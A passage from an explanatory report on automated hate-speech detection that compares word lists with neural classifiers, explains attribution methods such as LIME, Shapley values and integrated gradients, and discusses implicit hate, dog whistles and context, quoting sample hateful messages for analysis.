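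No such correction exists for a single person. If the police acted on every flag in the example, about 86 per cent of the messages they acted on would be harmless. The overview *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) argues that explainability can protect free speech when detection may lead to punishment, because it helps people rebut errors. That is a fair point about each case, but 4,950 harmless messages would still be wrongly flagged, and the people who wrote them would have to rebut the errors.

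To reach 95 per cent precision with the same recall, the program could wrongly flag only about 42 of the 99,000 harmless messages, or one in 2,350. Textgain's result on the 2015 posts suggests that a narrow list might come close to this on random messages. But antisemitic messages are rarer than hateful ones in general. If one message in 1,000 were antisemitic, a list with 80 per cent recall and a 0.1 per cent false positive rate would produce 80 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones in 100,000 messages.

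The risk of a wrong flag also grows with the number of messages the police check per person. With a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, somebody who has written 1,000 harmless posts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrong flag, assuming the errors are independent. In reality errors cluster, so most people would have no wrong flags, while a historian of Nazi Germany might have dozens.

Human review can remove many of these errors, but it takes a lot of work. Reading the 5,750 flagged messages in the example would take one person 16 hours at ten seconds each. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that catching more than 80 per cent of hateful tweets with the best public models would mean having people review at least 10 per cent of all tweets, which for English meant 5.1 million a day. Reviewing only 1 per cent would catch 20 to 40 per cent of hateful tweets in most of the languages and countries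 studied.

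## How do highlights from neural networks differ?

A neural network may make fewer errors than a word list, but it has no matched words to highlight. It turns each word into numbers and repeatedly mixes them with the other words' numbers before it outputs a score, so no single step shows how much a word such as "parasites" contributed. Highlighting therefore requires a definition of a word's contribution, and researchers have proposed several that don't always give the same results.

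### LIME: delete words and fit a line

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which works with any classifier because it only needs the scores. Take message A, "A horde of parasites is crossing the border". LIME makes many copies with randomly chosen words missing and has the network score each one. It then looks for a simple formula that predicts these scores from the words present:

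g(z) = w0 + w1 × z1 + … + wn × zn

Here zi is 1 if the copy contains word i and 0 if it doesn't. LIME chooses the weights that minimise

sum over all copies of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the network's score for the copy, and π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original message. It also limits how many words can have a weight other than zero. The display colours those words, often using one colour for words that raised the score and another for words that lowered it.

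A LIME weight therefore estimates how much a word changes the score in messages very similar to this one. Ribeiro and colleagues claim no more than that, and they warn that if the network's score varies sharply even among similar messages, there may be no faithful formula of this kind. LIME can measure how badly the formula fits, so a developer could show that figure next to the highlight.

The best example in the LIME paper is a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting" and "Host", a problem the accuracy figure did not reveal. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

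### Shapley values: divide the score fairly

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a method from game theory for dividing a payout among people who worked together. Imagine adding the words to the message one at a time and noting how much each one raises the score. The rise depends on the order, so a word's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. If v(S) is the score when only the words in the set S are present, the value of word i among n words is

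φi = sum over all sets S without i of |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

With two words there are only two orders. Suppose a network gives message A these invented scores when "horde", "parasites" or both are missing and the other words stay in place:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---:|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Only "horde" | 0.15 |
| Only "parasites" | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.95 |

"Horde" raises the score by 0.10 if it is added first and by 0.50 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. "Parasites" raises the score by 0.40 if added first and by 0.80 if added second, so its value is 0.60. The two values add up to 0.90, the whole increase from 0.05 to 0.95.

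Separately, the two words would have added a total of only 0.50. The other 0.40 comes from their combination, and the Shapley values split it equally between them. A reviewer who sees only 0.30 and 0.60 can't tell that nearly half of the increase comes from the words appearing together.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The words' contributions must add up to the score, a missing word must contribute nothing, and a word's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the word adds at least as much in every combination. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee that its values meet these conditions. For example, if LIME weights copies with none, one or both of the words missing at 1, 0.5 and 0.25, it assigns 0.37 to "horde" and 0.67 to "parasites", and its formula predicts a score of 0.91 instead of 0.95.

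Shapley values are less objective than the proof makes them sound. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the solution is unique only after someone has chosen v, which means deciding what counts as a word being absent. A program can delete the word, replace it with a blank or average over other words that could fill its place. Deleting "parasites" leaves "A horde of is crossing the border", and the network's score for such a broken sentence may reveal little about the real one. Exact values are also slow to compute because a post of 20 words has more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate them from a sample.

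### Integrated gradients and attention

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, require access to the inside of the network. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one of the input numbers changes slightly. The method starts from an empty baseline, for text usually a row of zeros in place of each word's numbers, and moves in a straight line to the real message, adding up the gradients on the way:

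IGi = (xi − bi) × ∫ ∂f(b + α × (x − b)) / ∂xi dα, with α running from 0 to 1

Here x is the message, b is the baseline and i is one of the input numbers. A word's contribution is the sum of the results for its numbers. As with Shapley values, the contributions add up to the difference between the message's score and the baseline's. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists two further advantages. If the message differs from the baseline in one feature and gets a different score, that feature gets some of the credit, and two networks that always give the same scores get the same explanations.

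Attention weights are the easiest source of highlights because many networks calculate them anyway. They determine how much each word's numbers feed into the next step, but a word can feed into a step without pushing the score up or down. In *Explaining Offensive Language Detection*, Risch, Ruff and Krestel found that a network's attention gave sensible highlights for toxic comments and misleading ones for harmless comments. The weights always add up to 1, so even a harmless comment gets highlights, often on the punctuation. The weights were also the same whichever label one wanted to explain.

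A network can have many sets of attention weights. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 sets each, and a developer has to pick one of the 144 or average several. Researchers disagree about whether any of them explain the network's predictions. *ToxCCIn* (Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2021) cites two 2019 papers on the question, "Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation".

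### Why two methods mark different words

The methods can disagree even about a model that everyone understands. A lexicon classifier that scores a message by its highest-rated word gives message A 0.875, for "parasites", and ignores the 0.5 for "horde". Deleting "horde" changes nothing, so a method that deletes one word at a time gives it 0. Its Shapley value is 0.25, the average of the 0.5 it adds when counted before "parasites" and the 0 it adds when counted after. Both figures are correct, but deletion measures how the score would change if the author removed the word, while Shapley values divide credit for the score among the words.

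Integrated gradients also differ from Shapley values because they depend on how the network responds to partly present words, which no real message contains. Suppose a score is x × y², where x and y are two words' inputs and run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The score is 0 unless both words are present, so each has a Shapley value of one half. Integrated gradients give one third to x and two thirds to y, because the path from the baseline passes through partly present words, where the score reacts more strongly to y.

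In practice, the highlights from different explanation methods differ more as the model becomes more complex. Risch and colleagues compared LIME with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the classifier's score backwards through the network and divides it up at each layer. The two methods gave almost identical highlights for a simple linear classifier but considerably different ones for a neural network. LIME also took up to 40 times as long.

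*Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) examines a neural network's errors. The network classified 94 per cent of 4,000 news comments correctly but found only 62 per cent of the toxic ones. When it flagged a harmless comment, Shapley values sometimes attributed most of the score to a single swear word or political term. Integrated gradients spread the score over many words, and in toxic comments the network missed, the contributions were weak and scattered. The concentrated highlight is probably more useful to a reviewer because it gives them something specific to reject.

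Dhara and Sheth think that integrated gradients capture more of the context. They may be right, but in the one comment for which they list the figures, "to" ranked third by contribution and "http" seventh, which looks more like noise than context. They compared a few examples by eye and didn't test which method was more faithful.

### How to test a highlight

The usual test of faithfulness is to remove the highlighted words and run the network again. Let p(x) be the probability that the network gives to its chosen label for message x, and let r be the highlighted words. ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of language models, uses two measures:

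comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the highlighted words lowers the score a lot, and sufficiency near 0, meaning that keeping only those words barely changes it. In the invented example, removing "horde" and "parasites" lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.05, so comprehensiveness is 0.90. If the two words alone scored 0.85, sufficiency would be 0.10. If removing "border" lowered the score only to 0.93, a highlight on "border" would have a comprehensiveness of 0.02.

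Both measures have weaknesses. Highlighting the entire message would give perfect sufficiency and normally very high comprehensiveness, so a fair comparison has to fix the number of highlighted words. Removing words also creates broken sentences. LIME chooses its words by deleting some and measuring how the score changes, so Risch and colleagues suspect it has an unfair advantage in any test that also deletes words.

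Plausibility tests compare the highlight with a rationale, the words that a human annotator marked. Token F1 is the F1 score from earlier, applied to words instead of messages. Another measure is intersection over union (IOU):

IOU = number of words in both / number of words in either

Suppose a person marks "horde" and "parasites" in message A, and a network highlights "parasites" and "border". The two selections share one of three distinct words, so the IOU is 0.33, while token F1 is 0.5. Researchers often report IOU F1, which counts a highlight as a match only if its IOU exceeds 0.5, so this highlight would not count.

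### HateXplain

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first large collection of hate speech with rationales, 20,148 English posts from Twitter and Gab. The team tried out 621 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 253. Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the group it targeted. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers marked the words that justified the label. The original workers weren't always available for this step, so some rationales explain a label that someone else chose.

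Agreement on the labels was moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three workers chose different labels for 919 posts. The rationales averaged about 5.5 words in posts of about 23. Mathew and colleagues used word lists to find the posts, which probably makes the collection easier for word-level explanations than ordinary hate speech. The most common content words in the hateful rationales were two slurs and the word "moslems", which appeared in 30 per cent of hateful posts.

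The team then trained several networks, some of them on the rationales as well as the labels, and took the five highest-ranked words as each network's highlight. The table shows two kinds of network, BERT and an older type (BiRNN) that processes the words in sequence:

| Network | Highlight from | Accuracy | Token F1 | IOU F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BiRNN with rationales | Attention | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
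| BERT | Attention | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| BERT with rationales | Attention | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| BERT with rationales | LIME | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

BERT trained with rationales was the most accurate network, but its highlights matched the human ones less well than those of the much less accurate BiRNN. Its attention weights also had the worst sufficiency of all ten combinations tested. Mathew and colleagues conclude that models should not be chosen on accuracy alone, and that a slightly less accurate one with better explanations may sometimes be preferable.

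Much of the accurate network's poor result may come from the method used to explain it. The same network had the highest comprehensiveness of all when LIME was used instead of attention. Fixing the highlights at five words also lowers the plausibility scores, since a post with only one slur to mark gets four wrong words.

### Training networks to mark the right words

If a network's attention falls on the wrong words, one can train it to fall on the right ones. Eilertsen and colleagues did this with BERT and the HateXplain rationales by minimising

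total error = classification error + α × mismatch between attention and rationale

With α at 0, attention had almost no correlation with the human rationales (−0.08). With α at 100, the correlation was 0.65, and in a similar test on Portuguese comments it reached 0.76. The main results are for an α of 10, which gave an IOU F1 of 0.54 and a token F1 of 0.65 in English, far above anything in the table. Accuracy was 0.70, about the same as before.

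The highlights did not become more faithful to the same degree. Comprehensiveness was 0.42, slightly below the 0.45 that Mathew and colleagues measured for ordinary BERT attention. This isn't very surprising, because Eilertsen and colleagues trained only one of the 144 sets of attention weights. The network could learn to focus that set on the words people mark while relying heavily on the other 143 to classify the text.

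Two of their examples suggest that something like this happens. One post used a slur in a friendly way, as some Black Americans do, and the network correctly classified it as inoffensive. Yet 99 per cent of the attention was on the slur, so a reviewer would see it highlighted in a post the network had cleared. Another post compared letting in refugees to letting "rabid foxes" into a chicken coop. Training moved the attention to the words people had marked, but the network still labelled the post offensive instead of hateful. The probability it gave the correct label rose from 7 to 39 per cent, though, so the rationales may have taught the network something too.

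*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of rationale. In 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments, experts marked the words that expressed a moral judgement, for example about harm, cheating or betrayal. Training a Portuguese version of BERT on these marks raised IOU F1 from 0.76 to 0.84 and improved sufficiency from 0.07 to 0.04 (lower is better), while comprehensiveness fell from 0.17 to 0.15. Vargas and colleagues describe the new highlights as more concise and still faithful, but removing the highlighted words had little effect on the network's predictions with or without this training.

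Even experts can read these measures in opposite ways. Eilertsen and colleagues reported a sufficiency of −0.036 on Portuguese comments, meaning the network was more confident when given only the highlighted words. They thought the rest of the comment had been interfering with its prediction. Francielle Vargas co-wrote that paper, but another paper by Vargas and colleagues cites the same figure as a sign that the highlights and the predictions are inconsistent.

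*X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) provides rationales for about 17,000 posts in Hindi, Telugu and English. One Hindi post says that anyone who feels offended may comment, since dogs are allowed to bark. The annotator marked the words for "feel offended", "dogs" and "bark", but three large language models marked only "dogs". A network trained mostly on languages other than Hindi could easily miss the insult in the same way.

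Rehman and colleagues also show that highlights depend on the explanation method. They explained the same Hindi network with LIME and with their own method, which compares the network's output for the whole post with its output for single words, pairs and triples. Token F1 was 0.31 with LIME and 0.39 with their method, although the network and its decisions were identical.

### People mark different words too

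Every plausibility score assumes there is a correct set of words to mark. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far annotators agree on that set. The average IOU between annotators was 0.35 on the English posts in HateXplain and 0.67 on a Portuguese collection annotated by two experts. A typical HateXplain annotator would therefore fail the 0.5 test if judged against another annotator's marks.

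Some of this disagreement is about what makes a post wrong. One HateXplain post calls supporters of illegal immigration and Islamic refugees "idiot liberal progressives". Two annotators labelled it hateful and marked "illegal" but not "idiot". The third labelled it offensive and marked "idiot" but not "illegal". Each rationale fits its label, but a majority vote on each word discards the third annotator's reason.

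Muscato and colleagues therefore also trained networks on graded rationales, in which a word counts for more if more annotators marked it. These networks often did as well as those trained on majority rationales or better, though not on every measure. The choice of rationale greatly affected the highlights. In English, the highlights from a network trained on majority marks and one trained on graded marks had an average IOU of only 0.42.

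Rehman and colleagues reduced disagreement among their annotators by giving them more guidance and having them all annotate the posts again. Agreement rose from 61–80 per cent to 81–85 per cent. This makes a network's score easier to interpret, but the standard it is scored against partly reflects the guidance. The labels are also uncertain. Eilertsen and colleagues considered 335 labels in their HateXplain test set doubtful, about one in six, and their network's F1 rose from 0.68 to 0.80 when they left those posts out.

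### Faithful highlights and convincing ones

A lexicon classifier would get ideal results on both tests of faithfulness if the display coloured every match. For every flagged message, removing the coloured words would bring the score to 0, so comprehensiveness would equal the full score. Keeping only those words would leave the score unchanged, so sufficiency would be 0. The highlights can still be implausible, as with "parasites" in the post about ticks.

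Models that learn a weight for each word share this problem. Risch and colleagues included a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates from labelled comments how strongly each word indicates toxicity. People can follow its calculation, but it gave high values to rare words such as "wazir" because too few of the labelled comments contained them. Highlighting such a word accurately showed what the classifier relied on, but gave no useful reason for calling a comment toxic.

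Neural highlights can fail in the opposite way, by giving a reviewer very convincing reasons for nearly random decisions. In the clearest case, reported by Vargas and colleagues, a multilingual version of BERT classified 53 per cent of comments correctly before any training on moral rationales. Half of the comments were offensive, so random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The model's highlights still had a token F1 of 0.88, but their comprehensiveness was 0.01, meaning that removing the highlighted words made almost no difference.

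Large language models add a further difficulty because people can ask them directly which words are hateful. Rehman and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and two other models, but could measure only plausibility because the models gave no probabilities from which to calculate the drop. The best highlights in their study combine words from their own network with a list from Llama 3.1. These match human rationales better, but Llama's words played no part in the network's decision. Newer language models will probably choose words that people find more convincing, which will make it harder to notice when the words had nothing to do with the decision.

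Xiang and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of lexicon classifiers and neural networks by building the highlight into the network. Their model scores every word in context and gives the whole post the highest word score, as a lexicon classifier does under the maximum rule. Annotators compared its three top words with those of a simpler word-weighting model on posts that most people would call toxic. They preferred its words in 54 per cent of cases and the simpler model's in 24 per cent.

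This highlight shows which word set the score, but not why that word scored so high. The model wrongly flagged the sentence "I have never seen a suspect identified as a 'brown' man" because "brown" scored 0.53. When Xiang and colleagues replaced "suspect" with "mom", the score of "brown" fell to 0.14, and when they replaced it with "scammer", the score rose to 0.97. "Brown" was the highlighted word each time, even though its score changed because of a different word. A lexicon would have given "brown" the same rating in all three sentences.

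Operators who use a neural network can check each highlight before relying on it by removing the highlighted words and scoring the message again, which takes one more run of the network. If the score barely changes, the display should warn the reviewer that the highlight doesn't explain the flag.

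## Which hateful messages have no hateful words to highlight?

An operator can check a highlight only if the program flagged the message. Message C reads, "They are all the same, and you know what has to be done." Under a news report about asylum seekers, most people would understand it as a call to drive them out, or worse. But it probably matches nothing on any word list, so a lexicon classifier scores it 0, which the European Observatory of Online Hate would call "safe", and highlights nothing. A harmless message such as "The bus is late" gets the same result.

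The screen gives no sign that the program may have missed something. If a user reports message C and a moderator looks up its score, the word "safe" may even lead the moderator to doubt the complaint. "No listed terms found" would be a more accurate label.

A developer could add "you know what has to be done" to the list, but that would also flag plumbers, football coaches and gardeners with slugs. Whether a longer list helps depends on where the missing meaning lies:

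| Where the meaning lies | Mild example | Would a longer list catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| In an inference | "Count your spoons after the Roma family has left" | Rarely, because the words are ordinary |
| In a shared code | "More Swedes in our building", meaning people of North African descent | Yes, once the developer knows the code, but it would also flag posts about Swedes |
| In the conversation or the speaker | "A brick is more effective", in reply to a post saying that a woman should be hit with a chair | No |
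| In an attached image | "The new neighbours have arrived", above a photo of rats | No |

Message C belongs in two rows because readers need the conversation to know who "they" are and must infer what "has to be done".

### Hate that readers have to infer

Researchers use the term "implicit hate" for hateful messages that contain no slurs or openly hostile words. For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) collected examples from 4.7 million tweets that prominent American hate groups posted between 2015 and 2017. They selected tweets with words typical of each group's ideology, then removed any that an existing classifier flagged as offensive or that contained a term from Hatebase or a public list of swear words. Crowd workers labelled about 19,000 of the remaining tweets and judged 4,909 implicitly hateful and 933 explicitly hateful.

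A lexicon classifier using those two lists would have missed all 5,842 tweets. This follows from how the team built the collection, so it doesn't measure what share of all hate speech is implicit, but it does show that hate groups can produce a great deal of hateful material without any listed word. A longer list might catch some of the 933 explicit tweets, since their wording is direct.

Three research assistants then sorted the implicit tweets by type, after dropping about 15 per cent that they didn't consider hateful:

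| Type | Example | Share of 4,153 tweets |
|---|---|---:|
| White grievance | A complaint that "Black lives matter" is racist towards white people | 35% |
| Incitement | A promise that Germans will rise again, as under Hitler | 28% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | A request that black people in Chicago stop killing each other | 25% |
| Inferiority | A remark that it is no coincidence that the best places to live are mostly white | 6% |
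| Irony | Mock horror that Disney will have to hire Americans | 3% |
| Threats | A demand to end all non-white immigration | 1% |
| Other | | 1% |

Many of these tweets name a group, but rating words such as "black" or "white" above 0 would flag an enormous amount of ordinary writing.

Learned models did better, though not all of them did well. Perspective had an F1 of 0.55 on test tweets from the collection. About 36 per cent of those tweets were implicitly hateful, judging by the precision, recall and accuracy that ElSherief and colleagues report, so a program that flagged every tweet would have scored 0.53. A simple model trained on the words in labelled tweets scored 0.64, and the best version of BERT scored 0.70, with a recall of 73 per cent. Ordinary words evidently carry some information when the writers belong to hate groups. But BERT also learned to flag harmless tweets that contained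 words such as "Jew" and "Black".

The team examined 100 hateful tweets that BERT had missed. Only 15 contained a coded symbol that a developer could add to a list, such as "#WPWW" for "white pride world wide". In 25, the problem was how the tweet presented a person or group, as in a headline about three convicted Muslims. In 19, it was the relation between parts of the text, as in "I like him and he's white", where "and" suggests "because". Highlighting "and" would mark the crucial word without explaining what it implies. ElSherief and colleagues had annotators write out what each tweet implied, which is closer to what a reviewer needs.

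### Toxic comments with nothing to mark

If people can't point to the offending words, no program can highlight them correctly. The competition for which Palomino and colleagues built their word list gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, took 10,629 news-site comments that most raters in an earlier project had judged toxic. They asked up to seven people per comment to mark the words responsible, and counted a passage as toxic if a majority had marked it.

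*WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), a paper by one of the competing teams, reports that 485 of the 7,939 training comments (6.1 per cent) had no marked passage. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) gives the same percentage, and 1.8 per cent for a second collection, from Twitter and Gab. The rate was higher in the competition's test comments, which had an average of 0.92 marked passages each, so at least 8 per cent had none.

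Some comments without a marked passage do contain words to highlight. Raters also marked nothing if they thought a comment was harmless or all of it was toxic, and when they marked different words, there might be no majority for any one word. One such comment reads "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove". Palomino and colleagues found another that calls somebody a "belligerent buffoon" and a traitor. It contained no words from the three public swear-word lists they used, but a developer could fix that by adding "buffoon" to a list.

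However, the collection probably contains too little implicit hate. The original raters were looking for toxicity, so they might have missed politely worded hate. More than 6,000 of the training comments were insults, and most marked passages were single words, the most common being "stupid" and "idiot". Among hateful messages in general, the share with nothing to mark could be well above 6 per cent.

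Word lists did respectably in the competition. The winning system, which combined three neural models, had an F1 of 0.71. A list of words that were common inside the marked passages of the training comments and rare outside them scored 0.65, with higher precision than the winner. The best attempt to extract the passages from a post-hoc explanation used BERT and Shapley values and scored 0.60, though it was at a disadvantage because it wasn't trained on marked passages. When the word list's developers added related words from a dictionary or from word embeddings, recall rose but F1 fell by about one point.

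The comments without marked passages were much harder. A program got a full score for such a comment if it marked nothing and zero if it marked anything. Many programs marked something, and several teams reported extremely poor results on them. The same thing could happen with a neural classifier that correctly flagged message C. LIME would still give its largest weight to some word, perhaps "done", and the reviewer would see a highlight on a word that isn't hateful.

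### Codes that only some readers know

A dog whistle is an expression that means something innocent to most people and something else, often hateful, to an in-group. "Cosmopolitan", for example, can mean "worldly" or "Jewish". If anyone objects, the speaker can claim to have meant only the innocent sense. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, with more than 1,000 spellings and variants.

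Researchers tested whether dog whistles, or coded terms for a group, lower a classifier's scores for hateful sentences. They took 237 hateful sentence templates from the test set HateCheck and filled the gap in each with the ordinary name of a group, a slur or a dog whistle. The classifier, Perspective, gave the sentences with dog whistles lower average scores for both toxicity and attacks on identity, although the rest of the wording was identical. Slurs also scored lower on average than the ordinary names, perhaps because Perspective didn't recognise some of them as referring to a group.

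Developers can list codes, unlike implicit hate in general, but a code's innocent meaning may be the more common one, as Mendelsohn and colleagues warn about terms such as "bankers". In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) searched Reddit and US congressional records for the glossary's terms and found more than 7 million matches. They gave GPT-4 a random 100,000 of these, with each term's coded meaning, and asked three times whether the writer had used the term in that sense. They kept a match only if the answer was the same each time, which left 16,550 coded uses.

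When they checked 400 of these by hand, 85 per cent were correct. That suggests about 14,000 real coded uses, or one match in seven. The true share is higher, because the method misses some coded uses to avoid false positives, but a program that flagged every match would probably still be wrong more often than right.

Even a correct match may not help the reviewer. Kruk and colleagues showed 62 crowd workers sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. The workers correctly judged 67 per cent of the time whether a sentence contained one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and chose the correct definition less than half the time. A reviewer who sees "soy" in red and doesn't know that it can mock liberal men as effeminate will probably dismiss the flag as an error. A tool that uses a lexicon of codes therefore needs to show the coded meaning next to the highlight.

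GPT-4 and Gemini did better than the crowd workers, scoring about 87 per cent on the first question when the researchers gave them a few examples. Gemini also did best at defining the dog whistles, scoring 74 per cent. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones very probably recognise more codes. But a model can learn a code only from text that uses or explains it, so codes that are new or confined to small groups will remain difficult. *ToxiFrench* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o-mini explained a French post about the cost of "teachers and Swedes" as a simple comparison of prices. On some French forums, "Swedes" is a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. A human annotator who didn't know this meaning would probably have made the same mistake.

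A code can also be a whole sentence. *Decoding Hate*, a 2026 essay from the Decoding Antisemitism research project, discusses the comment "Dan is not suicidal", which users repeatedly left under the posts of an influencer named Dan. The essay interprets the comment as a hint that if he dies, a hidden Jewish power will have murdered him and made it look like suicide. A developer could add the exact sentence to a list, but the list would miss the same comment about someone with another name, and a pattern that matched any name would also flag comments from worried relatives. The essay also reports that in published studies, about three quarters of antisemitic comments scored below Perspective's toxicity thresholds.

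People also change their vocabulary once they know which words are on the lists. Developers can look for new codes, and *IYKYK* (2025) describes earlier work that finds candidates from social patterns in online conversations and from changes over time. This shortens the delay between when a code appears and when it is added to the list, but messages that contain it score 0 until then.

### Meaning from the conversation

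To measure how much the conversation matters, several teams have had people label the same messages with and without what came before them, with results that seem to conflict. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, used 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Showing annotators the previous comment and the discussion's title changed 13 labels (5.2 per cent), nine of them from harmless to toxic. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, found a similar 5.3 per cent for 10,000 comments on news sites, but there context lowered the toxicity rating more often than it raised it.

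Two other studies found larger effects. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had people label 8,018 tweets, and the share judged abusive fell from 18 to 10 per cent when they could read the earlier tweets. For *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) had annotators label 6,846 Reddit replies as hateful, neutral or opposed to hate. They write that most labels changed with context, but their table implies that about 38 per cent did. Context probably mattered more in this study because they chose exchanges in which the reply or the comment it answered contained a term from a list of hate words.

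An effect of 5 per cent sounds negligible, but nearly all of the Wikipedia comments were harmless with or without context. For missed hate, it is more useful to ask how many of the messages that people judge abusive in context seem harmless alone. The three studies that give enough detail suggest that it is a large share:

| Study | Labels changed | Abusive or hateful in context | Of these, not when read alone |
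|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, Wikipedia | 5% | 16 | 9 (56%) |
| Menini and colleagues, Twitter | 13% | 800 | about 200 (25%) |
| Yu and colleagues, Reddit | 38% | about 1,900 | about 800 (43%) |

The Wikipedia figure rests on only 16 comments. All three figures are also probably too high, since annotators make mistakes and some labels would change if people repeated the task. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) rechecked the 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed in the Twitter study in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*. They judged that the context had been necessary for 55 per cent. For 31 per cent, the annotators had made a mistake in one of the two rounds, and the other 14 per cent were unclear either way. Even if only half of the changes are real, a program that reads each message alone will miss a substantial part of the abuse.

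Word lists also look more accurate than they are when annotators label messages without context. In the Twitter study, the correlation between containing a swear word and being labelled abusive was 0.77 when annotators saw only the tweet and 0.39 when they saw the conversation. When a list is tested against labels made without context, many of its matches count as correct even though annotators who saw the conversation would reject them.

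Expanding the word list can't fix this, because "A brick is more effective" contains no hateful word to add. A developer could run the lexicon on the previous comment too, but adding up both comments' ratings wouldn't show whether the reply agrees or objects. Neural networks can in principle learn the difference, but early results were mixed. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no improvement when they gave their classifiers the previous comment, while Yu and colleagues found a significant one. Xenos and colleagues offer a likely reason, having found that the previous comment made Perspective more accurate only on comments whose ratings clearly depended on context, which are rare in a random sample.

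### Meaning from the speaker or an image

A post that feigns horror at Disney hiring Americans reads as an attack on non-white workers because it comes from hate-group circles. A trade unionist could post the same sentence to complain about outsourcing. A lexicon classifier would give both posts the same score, and only someone who looked at the accounts could tell them apart. An operator could add the author's history to the score, but it would then flag people partly for what they had written before, and a highlight on the current message wouldn't show that.

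When a post includes an image, the caption may be harmless on its own, as in the example of the new neighbours. Software can extract any words inside the picture and check them against the lexicon, but the insult comes from pairing the caption with the rats. Anuchitanukul and colleagues cite research in which adding visual information significantly improved the detection of abusive memes. A reviewer who receives only the text of such a post can't judge it, however well the program explains its score.

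## When do hateful words appear in messages that are not hateful?

Word lists also flag harmless messages because they contain listed words. Message B reads "Calling refugees a horde of parasites is how it starts". The writer has to repeat language from message A ("A horde of parasites is crossing the border") to warn people about such language.

### Why no threshold separates messages A and B

Suppose that "horde" and "parasites" are the only listed words in either message. Let M(x) be the entries that match message x, and let g be whatever rule turns their ratings into a score. A pure lexicon classifier then calculates

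score(x) = g(M(x))

Messages A and B match the same entries, so M(A) = M(B), and therefore

score(A) = g(M(A)) = g(M(B)) = score(B)

This holds for any g. Under the product rule, for instance, both messages score 0.94, and changing the rating for "parasites" would change both scores equally. Their highlights and category labels are also identical, because they too depend only on the matches.

The program flags both messages if the threshold is 0.94 or lower and neither if it is higher, so it always gets one of them wrong. On a test set made up entirely of such pairs, its accuracy would be 50 per cent at any threshold.

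The scores can differ if the list also contains "refugees" as a neutral entry rated 0. Under the plain average, message B would then drop from 0.69 to 0.46. But "A horde of refugees, all parasites" would also score 0.46, so the lower score does not depend on what the author thinks of refugees.

Dividing the sum of the ratings by the number of words also gives messages A and B different scores, and a threshold of 0.15 would even classify both correctly. Small changes in wording show that this is luck:

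| Message | Words | Sum of ratings / words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Don't say "horde of parasites" | 5 | 0.275 |
| Message A | 8 | 0.172 |
| Message B | 10 | 0.138 |
| A horde of parasites is crossing the border again this week | 11 | 0.125 |

The highest score goes to a message against hateful language and the lowest to a hateful message with three extra words.

### Negation rules, combinations and exceptions

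To separate the two messages for the right reason, the program has to use other words in them. The simplest repair is a negation rule, which might cancel a match if "not", "no" or "never" is among the three words before it. This correctly clears "Refugees are not parasites", but it also clears "They are not people but parasites". It has no effect on message B, which contains no negation.

A developer could make an exception for reported speech by cancelling any match up to five words after "calling". That would clear message B, but it would also clear "I'm calling them parasites because they are". Ignoring quoted text wouldn't help with message B, which has no quotation marks, and hostile writers could escape detection by adding quotation marks.

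The developer could instead rate longer combinations, such as "parasites" followed by "crossing the border". These entries cause fewer mistakes but match fewer messages, and De Smedt and colleagues observed that people can think up a seemingly infinite variety of hateful combinations. With 2,000 entries and 20 phrases that might change their meaning, annotators would have to rate 40,000 pairs. General rules avoid that work, but each rule will be wrong for some entries.

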